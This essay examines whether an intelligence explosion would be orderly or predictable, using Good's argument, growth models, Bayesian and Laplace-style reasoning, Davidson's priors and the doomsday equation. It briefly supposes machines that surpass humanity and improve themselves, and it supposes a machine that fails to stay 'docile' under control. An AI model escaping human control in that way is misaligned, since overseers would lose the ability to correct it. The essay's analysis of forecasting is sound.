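# Would an intelligence explosion be disorderly and hard to predict, and does its absence so far count against it?

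## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would count as one?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and within a short time the resulting systems far surpass human abilities. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea and made the classic argument for it in the 1960s. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have disputed ever since whether it is possible, how fast it would happen and how people would fare. The dispute has recently become more practical because AI companies now use their own systems to do AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour.

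### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) makes the argument in one paragraph. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers too, so the process would repeat, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

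The argument depends on the premise about design, under which machines do the work of improving machines. Without that premise, a machine could outperform everyone at chess, medicine and mathematics while human engineers still set the pace at which machines improve.

However, the premise gives no reason to think that the second machine will be much better than the first, or that the third will take less time to arrive than the second did. If each generation adds half as much ability as the one before, every machine still designs a better successor, as Good's reasoning requires, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. Thorstad (2024) addresses this gap in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect the growth that is supposed to follow.

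Good did consider where the process might stop. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he sketched a route that began with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, moved on at many times the expense to that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, reached "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful", but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. He guessed the date would be 1978. In his 1965 paper, he was more cautious and wrote that the event would, more probably than not, occur within the twentieth century.

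B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with merely human intelligence, because it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied that for double the cost one could probably build an ultraintelligent one. Much of the later debate is about whether going from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence would really add so little to the cost.

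Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work, and even where the gains soon fizzle out. Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), use it more strictly, requiring that the mechanism that generates the improvements itself get better. On their usage, a fixed training recipe that produces a stronger programming model every month would not count unless a model replaced the recipe with a more productive one. Under either definition, an intelligence explosion is only one possible result of recursive self-improvement. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably will not cause one, according to the summary of a July interview, *Toby Ord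 on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), though he finds an explosion credible.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, and writers describe it by its speed and smoothness. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Thorstad criticises at length, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years.

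### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many people use "the singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion, but the word has referred to at least three ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of AI risk, sorted them into schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

The best-known advocate of the first school, accelerating change, is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

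The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term "singularity", represents the event horizon view. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do takes a mind at least as good. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and foresaw only a glut of technical riches without it.

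Good and Yudkowsky belong to the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

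Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware's capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They would contradict Vinge by claiming to outguess a superhuman mind. They would also contradict the explosion school, which holds that progress by then would be far faster than the old curve. This conflict affects how one reads the historical record, because decades of steady doubling are what the first school predicts but leave open whether a feedback loop will later bend the curve upwards.

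The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a curve goes to infinity in finite time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that only hyperbolic growth produces a singularity in this sense, although people now apply the word to almost any rapid takeoff.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount to a quantity in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

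A toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how a feedback loop could produce the third kind. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AIs running on those computers then take over making computers faster. At double speed, they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The last column of the table follows this model. The other two start from the same value and also reach 2 after two years.

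| Years elapsed | Linear: adds 1 every two years | Exponential: doubles every two years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | no value |

An observer who checked only at the start and after two years could not tell the three quantities apart. But the linear one takes almost two thousand years to grow a thousandfold, the exponential one takes twenty years, and the hyperbolic one takes about a day and a half less than four years.

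The infinity comes from adding up the doubling times. Exponential growth spends two years on every doubling, so endless doublings take endless time. Hyperbolic growth spends two years, then one, then a half, then a quarter, and that series adds up to four; infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the usual equation, the speed of growth is proportional to the current size raised to some power. A power of zero gives linear growth, a power of one gives exponential growth, and any power above one gives a hyperbolic curve with an infinity at a definite date. (Other equations yield curves that outrun every exponential and still never reach infinity, a possibility that Ord thinks modellers of self-improvement have neglected.)

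Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit slows the growth, and the curve becomes S-shaped. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it reached infinity in 2026. Thorstad reports that the United Nations now expects population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

A growth model that eventually fails may still describe much of the growth before that point. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. If real growth departed from the model only in the final days, the difference would matter little, because the thousandfold increase would already have happened. A sceptic therefore has to argue that limits would slow growth early, not just that nothing can grow to infinity.

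### What observation would count

An observer needs a finite test for an intelligence explosion, and the proposed definitions differ widely. In 1962, Good used "explosive" to mean only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he imagined major advances in medicine every month. Thorstad uses a far stricter definition, in which growth in general intelligence keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control humanity's fate. One yardstick he cites, from the philosopher David Chalmers, is a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

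AI companies have tried to write practical tests. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, set a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. One of its two triggers was models improving by a generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A critical essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that nobody could measure the threshold because OpenAI had defined neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It proposes a halt once models reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take people two months, as measured by an independent body.

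A reasonable working test has three conditions: AI research makes years' worth of earlier progress in months, the pace is still rising, and capability ends up far beyond the human level. A case can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. Ord imagines self-improvement that makes everything happen ten times faster and then speeds up no further. Progress would follow the same curve as before, but with a decade's worth each year. This would meet the first condition but not the second, and Ord still considers it dangerous.

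The claim that "the pace is still rising" also means little without a specified scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Counting calendar time, as OpenAI did, only partly solves this problem, because someone still has to judge whether this year's advance is as large as the one from 2024.

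*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops in which AI improves software, also improves chip design, or also improves chip manufacture. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be automated first, while chip production involves building new factories and will probably be automated last. If the software loop is too weak to sustain an explosion by itself, then a year or two without one after AI takes over software research would be little evidence about the larger loops.

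The claim that no explosion has happened is clearly true by Thorstad's test but debatable by Good's 1962 wording, at least in mathematics, where Genewein and colleagues list an AI-produced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a single batch of hundreds of AI-produced manuscripts. In an online exchange titled *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, people talk past each other because they apply different tests. The post says a "slow rolling singularity" is already under way, and a commenter replies that there is no singularity. The post refers to Kurzweil's long acceleration, while the commenter assumes something much more abrupt. A third participant asks whether an ascent that took a week instead of a day would be too slow to count.

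### Four questions that can come apart

An intelligence explosion raises four separate questions: whether it will happen, whether anyone can forecast its timing and course, whether events would be orderly while it lasted, and whether the outcome would be good. People often answer all four at once, based on a general feeling of hope or alarm.

An intelligence explosion could be predictable and still very disorderly. Even if capability doubled on dates that everyone knew in advance, courts, armies and labour markets would have only months to absorb changes that used to take decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in a far shorter span. The problems they list include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI, and they argue that making AI systems pursue the goals people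 give them would not by itself deal with these.

A forecaster can also sometimes predict the result of a process without being able to predict its course. For example, a weak chess player cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can say with some confidence who will win.

A disorderly transition could also turn out well. Good expected his machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots, but he hoped that they would then suggest remedies. A calm transition could still end badly, since a machine might improve smoothly and fail to be docile. To estimate the value of the first ultraintelligent machine, Good started from another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He valued the machine at a million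 times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might do harm on that scale instead.

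## How much does the absence of an explosion so far count against one?

By the strict tests, no intelligence explosion has happened in the 61 years since Good published his argument. This is evidence that none is coming, as sceptics claim, only if one could have happened in that time. Similarly, a passenger who has waited an hour for a bus has reason to doubt the service, unless the first bus of the day has yet to leave.

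### The sceptics' case

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the argument from absence most bluntly, counting "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described. He writes that self-improvement experiments have produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that human researchers conceived every major advance in AI architecture between 2023 and 2025. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, yet the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concludes that such a long absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism", meaning that people should lower their probability of near-term catastrophe.

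Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models neared the top. El Louadi's graph of progress since 2012 has no upward bend, but it shows expected rather than measured performance. He calculated it from the growth in training compute (the computation used to train a model) with a standard formula. A line calculated this way stays straight as long as compute grows at a steady rate, even if AI has begun to help with the research.

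His point about human researchers is stronger, but proponents of an intelligence explosion can use it too. Good's argument starts with machines that do the work of designing machines. If people were still doing that work in 2025, the previous sixty years did not test Good's argument.

Thorstad relies less on how much time has passed without an explosion. He argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before anyone weighs the specific evidence, require extraordinary evidence. He considers it an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will undergo sustained, accelerating growth. He thinks people should give this hypothesis low credence until its proponents offer many excellent reasons for it, not just a few suggestive considerations or a demonstration that such growth is physically possible.

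This burden can be heavy. For example, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 rises to only about 9 percent after evidence that is 100 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Thorstad's principle follows from probability theory, so everyone in the debate can accept it, but they disagree about how low the prior should be. Thorstad sets it low because the growth would be so unusual, and he cites von Foerster's projection of an infinite population in 2026 as a warning against extending such curves. His strict version of the hypothesis also needs more evidence than a milder one would. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), an online essay, grants that most technologies advance without sudden jumps, but finds enough exceptions that someone who predicts a jump does not face "a colossal burden of proof".

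Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely, but he concedes in *Superintelligence* that no transition of that speed and size has occurred outside myth and religion. He therefore puts the base rate, the past frequency that people use as a starting estimate for the next case, at zero. He makes this point mainly to introduce a view that he then argues against.

The absence of an explosion so far deserves more weight than that, but how much depends on how often people have had reasons as good as Bostrom's for expecting one and been wrong. It is weak evidence if machines have never before been close to taking over their own design, and stronger evidence if people have repeatedly seen that prospect and nothing came of it. Good, who guessed 1978, is one such case. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argues that his reasons are weak anyway.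 Spare hardware and unused training material could each provide only one burst of progress, so his case has to rest on an enormous increase in the effort that goes into improving AI.

Any base rate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases it is drawn from. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) quotes with approval the psychologist Steven Pinker, who groups the singularity with domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which people imagined but never got. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky lists several rival classes. An online critic chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of 0 percent; Kurzweil chose Moore's law; and the economist Robin Hanson chose the great economic transitions, such as farming and industry, of which he counts perhaps four.

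Psychologists call this kind of comparison the outside view, and experiments favour it for familiar tasks. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips. Yudkowsky objects that this year's shopping closely resembles last year's, whereas an intelligence explosion may differ from every past case more than those cases differ from one another. He also thinks it is a bad sign that different people find different reference classes "obvious". That is a fair criticism of Pinker's comparison with jet-packs, and equally of anyone who confidently forecasts an explosion from the history of farming.

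### What 61 quiet years imply

Bayes' rule can measure how much the absence of an explosion so far counts against one. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observations if that hypothesis is true. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the new probabilities, or posteriors.

Suppose that in 1965 someone assigned a probability of one third to each of three hypotheses. Under "Never", no explosion will ever happen. Under "Steady chance", an explosion has a 1 percent chance of starting each year since 1965. Under "Threshold", an explosion can start only once AI does most AI research, which we assume did not happen in the 61 years since 1965.

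| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 61 quiet years | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 1 | 39% |
| Steady chance | 33% | 0.99^61, or about 0.54 | 21% |
| Threshold | 33% | 1 | 39% |

The years without an explosion lower the probability of Steady chance by more than a third. Never and Threshold started out equally likely and remain so, because under either one there was certain to be no explosion so far. They would still be equally likely after six hundred years without an explosion, if people did most of the research throughout.

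A sceptic might reject the equal shares and start with Never at 90 percent and the other two at 5 percent each. The same calculation then leaves Never at 92 percent, Steady chance at just under 3 percent and Threshold at 5 percent. This sceptic's confidence that no explosion will happen comes mostly from the starting shares, since the 61 years added only about 2 percentage points.

The absence counts more against people who expected an explosion soon. Good's better-than-even odds for the twentieth century amount to a chance of about 2 percent a year, and at that rate the probability of 61 years without an explosion is 0.29. At 5 percent a year, it is about 0.04. El Louadi is therefore right that the record is a reason to update, but the people who should update are those who thought an explosion could come at any time, no matter who was doing the research.

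After the update, Steady chance adds only about 0.2 percentage points (1 percent of 21 percent) to the probability of an explosion in the coming year. Anyone whose estimate is much higher must be relying on something like Threshold and must believe that the threshold is near.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The example assumed a 1 percent annual chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect when the chance is constant but unknown. He imagined a person who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and wants to know the probability that it will rise tomorrow.

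Laplace started by treating every value of the chance of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Each observation then shifts belief towards the values that made it more probable. After *n* failures and no successes, the expected chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). This is the fraction of successes after adding two imaginary trials, one a success and one a failure, to the real ones.

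If each year since 1965 counts as a trial, 61 years without an explosion give a chance of 1/63, or about 1.6 percent, of one in the next year. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is 10/72, or about 14 percent. Both figures fall with each year that passes without an explosion, but they never reach zero.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and for no more money. AGI might arrive without an explosion, so his percentages do not apply to an explosion, but his analysis of what past failure shows still applies. He counted 64 years of failure from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. The rule then gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20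 percent chance of arriving by 2036.

Davidson thought this figure much too high. The rule initially treats every value of the annual chance of success as equally likely. The average of those values is one half, so the rule gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Nobody familiar with ambitious research projects would have given those odds in 1956, and starting from them still makes the estimate too high after 64 years without success.

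The early predictions also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial. With two-year trials the chance of success within ten years is 83 percent, and with monthly trials it is 99 percent. This dependence weakens as the record grows. After 732 months without an intelligence explosion, monthly trials also give about a 1.6 percent chance of one in the next twelve months. The initial optimism has a more lasting effect, because only the failures bring the estimate down.

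### Semi-informative priors

Davidson addressed this problem by letting the user choose what Laplace had fixed. His framework has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. The number of "virtual successes" controls how fast failures lower that chance. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count, and the trial definition is what counts as one attempt.

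If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the expected chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson also set *v* at 1 for most of his calculations, but his central value for *N* was 300. With those values, 64 failed years lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. If *N* is 1,000, the drop is only 6 percent. So 64 years without AGI are only weak evidence for someone who always thought it would be hard to build.

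Davidson chose his first-trial probability by looking at reference classes. One was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He called the arguments from all these classes fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

He then changed what counts as a trial. In one version, a trial was a 1 percent increase in the total years of work AI researchers had done. In another, it was a 1 percent increase in the most compute anyone had used to develop an AI system. The table gives the resulting probabilities of AGI by 2036.

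| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate almost quadruples between the top row and the bottom one, although both use the same history of no AGI by the end of 2020. The difference comes from how fast the inputs were growing. Peer-reviewed AI papers had increased by 11.4 percent a year over two decades, while the number of researchers across all American research had grown by 4.3 percent a year. Compute had become about a hundred billion times cheaper since 1956, and spending on the largest training runs was rising steeply. Measuring trials in compute adds failed trials to the past, which gives more reason for pessimism, but it also adds so many new trials in the years to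 2036 that the forecast rises.

The start date matters most to people who say that nothing like this has happened in all of history. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting every year since 5000 BC as a failure cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9 percent to 0.22 percent. But a year in the Bronze Age should hardly count as an attempt to build AGI. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 trials, and the estimate rose to between 4 and 5 percent.

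Davidson combined all these versions, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. He emphasised that the failure to develop AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low probability. In his framework, someone whose estimate is below about 5 percent must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

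A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the exercise useless because no event in the history of AI was a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials are a convenience, and one can think directly about how much time, labour or compute AGI might need. He also tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its yearly probabilities of AGI were within a factor of two of his own.

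Two other limitations matter more here. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close existing systems are to AGI, so his 8 percent is a starting point from 2021, not an estimate for today. The framework also assumes that each trial has the same chance of success, so it cannot represent Threshold's claim that an event is very unlikely before some point and likely soon after.

The start date partly avoids this problem. Davidson defines it as a time before which failures are very weak evidence about the chance of later success. On Threshold, that time is when AI takes over most AI research. Anyone who accepts Threshold has no failures to count yet, so their estimate depends entirely on what they expect to happen after that point.

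### The regime-change argument

Yudkowsky gave a reason to discount the absence of an explosion so far in his essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008), which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes at length. He wrote that "our present life is no good indicator of things to come." He observed that Moore's law describes how quickly computers improve while humans do the research, and he thought it would be very odd if the same curve continued once the improving computers did the research themselves.

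*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that brains of essentially the same design, about 1,250 cubic centimetres in volume, produced every technology in recorded history. The historical record therefore shows what such brains can do with better tools and more knowledge, but it contains no case in which the researchers' own minds improved along with their inventions.

Yudkowsky compared this to an argument in economics. In the decades after the Second World War, while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation, economists saw a regular trade-off between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a statistical regularity is a poor guide once a new policy changes the behaviour that produced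 it, and that forecasters should model the underlying causes instead.

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart extended Moore's law unchanged to computers a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superhuman machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, because the doubling time should depend on how good the engineers are. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he thought it would be strange to expect their next generation of chips to take the usual eighteen months.

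Walsh objects to arguments from speed, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce intelligence, but it has less force against Yudkowsky's example, in which the minds are already capable researchers.

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known illustration of how a regular record can mislead. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. After about a hundred days, a chicken using Laplace's rule would be 99 percent sure of being fed the next day. It would be most confident on the morning of its death, because it would be relying on the number of past feedings without knowing why the man fed it.

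In *Surprised by Brains*, another of his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky tells a similar story about two observers who have never seen intelligence and who argue about the first humans. The sceptic points out that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without building complex machinery, and supposes that brains might at best work 50 percent faster than natural selection. One reader commented that the parable shows that radical change is possible, not that it is probable, and the same is true of Russell's chicken. People tell these stories because the pattern broke, and they have no memorable parable about the many times someone predicted a break and the pattern continued.

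A more direct objection is that the new regime began long ago. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and this feedback loop has produced steady doubling. *The Curve of Capability*, an online essay, explains that each generation of computers takes twice as much computing power to design in the same amount of time as the last, so the better tools only keep pace with the harder problem.

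Yudkowsky replies in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that computing power was not what limited the engineers. He guessed that giving Intel's staff much better or worse computers would change an eighteen-month doubling time by only a month or so. On his view, a feedback loop that runs through human minds is weak, and we can infer little from its history about one that bypasses them.

This answer defends the idea of a regime change but doesn't show what the new regime would be like. If further progress gets harder as fast as the researchers improve, even fully automated research would advance at a steady pace. The argument gives good reason not to count the years without an explosion as failed trials of automated research, but it doesn't show that automating research would cause one.

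### What would count against a threshold

Critics can reasonably complain that Threshold can explain away every failure. El Louadi considers the defence that AI has not yet reached the critical level. He replies that performance has improved smoothly with compute and data across more than six orders of magnitude, with no sudden transition. But those curves show how a model's performance varies with compute and data, not with who does the research, so they would not necessarily bend when AI took over the research.

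The bigger danger is that proponents could keep moving the threshold. If they respond to each disappointment by saying that AI was not really doing the research, no record could count against their view. They can avoid this by stating in advance what share of the work AI must do, who will measure it and how soon an explosion should follow.

Suppose proponents say that once AI does most AI research, an explosion has a 50 percent chance of starting each year. Three years without one after that point would have a probability of one in eight. Starting from the posteriors in the earlier table, Threshold would fall from 39 percent to about 8 percent, while Never would rise to 61 percent. If proponents had claimed only a 20 percent annual chance, Threshold would fall to 25 percent. Those three years would then count more against Threshold than the previous 61 years did.

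Those years would also bring more detailed evidence than the absence of an explosion. The hypothesis would lose support if AI research labour multiplied while the pace of progress stayed the same, or if each new generation of systems took as long to produce as the one before. Proponents could legitimately fall back on the slower feedback loops that run through chip design and chip factories if they had predicted a role for those loops beforehand and given them a separate deadline.

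Some versions of the hypothesis can be tested before AI crosses the threshold for an explosion. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that AI able to speed up research enormously will probably follow AI that speeds it up a little. If so, research should accelerate as AI's share of the work grows, and a large share with no acceleration would count against the hypothesis. Research could show no acceleration until the last moment only if the threshold is sharp, like the critical mass of a nuclear bomb. People who defend that version therefore need independent evidence that the threshold is sharp.

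They also need to say where the threshold lies. Walsh asks whether machines must surpass the average person or the most intelligent human who ever lived. He sees no reason why human intelligence should be a special point, though he allows that some tipping point may exist. A threshold based on the share of research done by machines avoids much of this difficulty, because it doesn't require comparing machines with people in general. But that share is still hard to measure. OpenAI's count of agent workdays measures how much effort the agents contributed, but not whether they chose the experiments or had the ideas that mattered.

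Yudkowsky made a bolder prediction in *Hard Takeoff*. He argued that a system that improves itself should either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate sharply, because only a finely balanced rate of diminishing returns would produce something in between. If he is right, several years of steady, moderately faster progress after the crossing would be surprising. A reader objected that Yudkowsky could not call this middle path unlikely while also saying that no mathematics would predict the trajectory. The two claims are compatible, since an astronomer who can't plot an asteroid's exact course may still know that very few of its possible courses hit the Earth. But Yudkowsky needs some independent estimate of how narrow a range of returns would produce the middle path.

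### Observer selection

All these calculations assume that someone would be around to notice an explosion. If one had killed everybody in 1990, nobody would be alive now to count the years without one. In 2010 the astronomer Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this gap in the records survivors can have the "anthropic shadow". They argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that leave few or no observers.

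The correction would change the earlier numbers slightly. It uses the probability of a quiet record given that people are alive to read it. If half of all explosions would kill everyone, that probability is 0.70 under Steady chance, instead of 0.54, and the posteriors become 37 percent for Never, 26 percent for Steady chance and 37 percent for Threshold. If every explosion would kill everyone, the quiet years would not be evidence for or against any of the three hypotheses, and each would return to a probability of one third.

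Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that the historical record needs this correction. One reason is that our survival is evidence against lethal explosions being common, since we would have been less likely to survive if they were. Similarly, a man who has survived ten rounds of Russian roulette with an unfamiliar gun should suspect that it is mostly empty, even though he could not have drawn any conclusion had he died. The dispute makes little practical difference to AI, because anyone can examine the computers of 1975 or 1995 and see that they were nowhere near able to do AI research.

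A different selection argument points towards an early date, but it assumes that AI will arrive. In a comment on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader notes that more people think about AI timing as AI approaches. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, a typical member of the group lives about one doubling time before then. Members of any fast-growing movement could reason the same way, even if what they were waiting for never happened.

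Other planets provide a much larger sample than the Earth alone. An intelligence explosion on one of them might produce machines that spread from star to star, and astronomers have found no sign of any. Their absence is evidence against a combination of three claims: that technological species are common, that they usually create such machines, and that the machines usually expand in ways that telescopes could detect. It does not show which claim is false. If humans are the only technological species within view, the sky would look just as empty even if an explosion were certain to happen here. The absence is hard to explain by supposing that AI destroys the species that build it, since the machines would survive and could expand in their makers' place. If such machines had reached the Earth long ago, humans might never have evolved.

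## What does the long history of growth suggest?

Nobody has yet seen what happens when machines take over AI research, so people look to older feedback loops for a guide. The usual example is human history, in which population and economic output tended to grow faster as they grew larger over thousands of years. Some researchers think this makes another burst of growth likely. The most famous extrapolation of this pattern wrongly predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, which was last month.

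### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and can join forces against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster.

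They expressed this idea as a growth rate that rises with *N*, the number of people:

growth rate = *a* × *N*^(1/*k*)

If *k* is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Solving the equation gives the population at any date *t*:

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

Here *K* sets the scale, and *t*₀ is the date when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The authors called that date doomsday.

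They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, dropped any that seemed to copy another, and looked for the constants that fitted best. These were 0.99 for *k*, 179 billion for *K*, and 2026.87 for doomsday, give or take 5.5 years. So the population in any year was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent.

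As in Solomonoff's model of computing speed, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In round numbers, if a population of 100 million at the start of the Christian era had doubled in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250, and so on, it would have reached 1.6 billion by 1875 and become infinite in 2000.

The choice of 13 November was a joke. The fitted value of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen also noted that the margin of error in the paper's fine print runs from 2021 to 2032. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to limit population growth themselves before the planet's finite resources limited it.

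### When and why the curve failed

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. Yet population growth had stopped accelerating much earlier. According to Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had since halved.

These dates fit together because population grew faster in the 1960s than the equation implies. For 1968 the equation gives a growth rate of only about 1.7 percent. The extra growth put population ahead of the equation, and that lead took years to disappear as actual growth slowed and the equation's rate rose, reaching almost 3 percent a year by 1993. For the middle of 2023 the equation gives about 54 billion people, when there were about 8 billion.

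Population left the curve because people had fewer children. Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay. Cohen concludes that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families. But the curve would have failed anyway, because eighteen months before doomsday the population would have had to double in about nine months, the length of a pregnancy.

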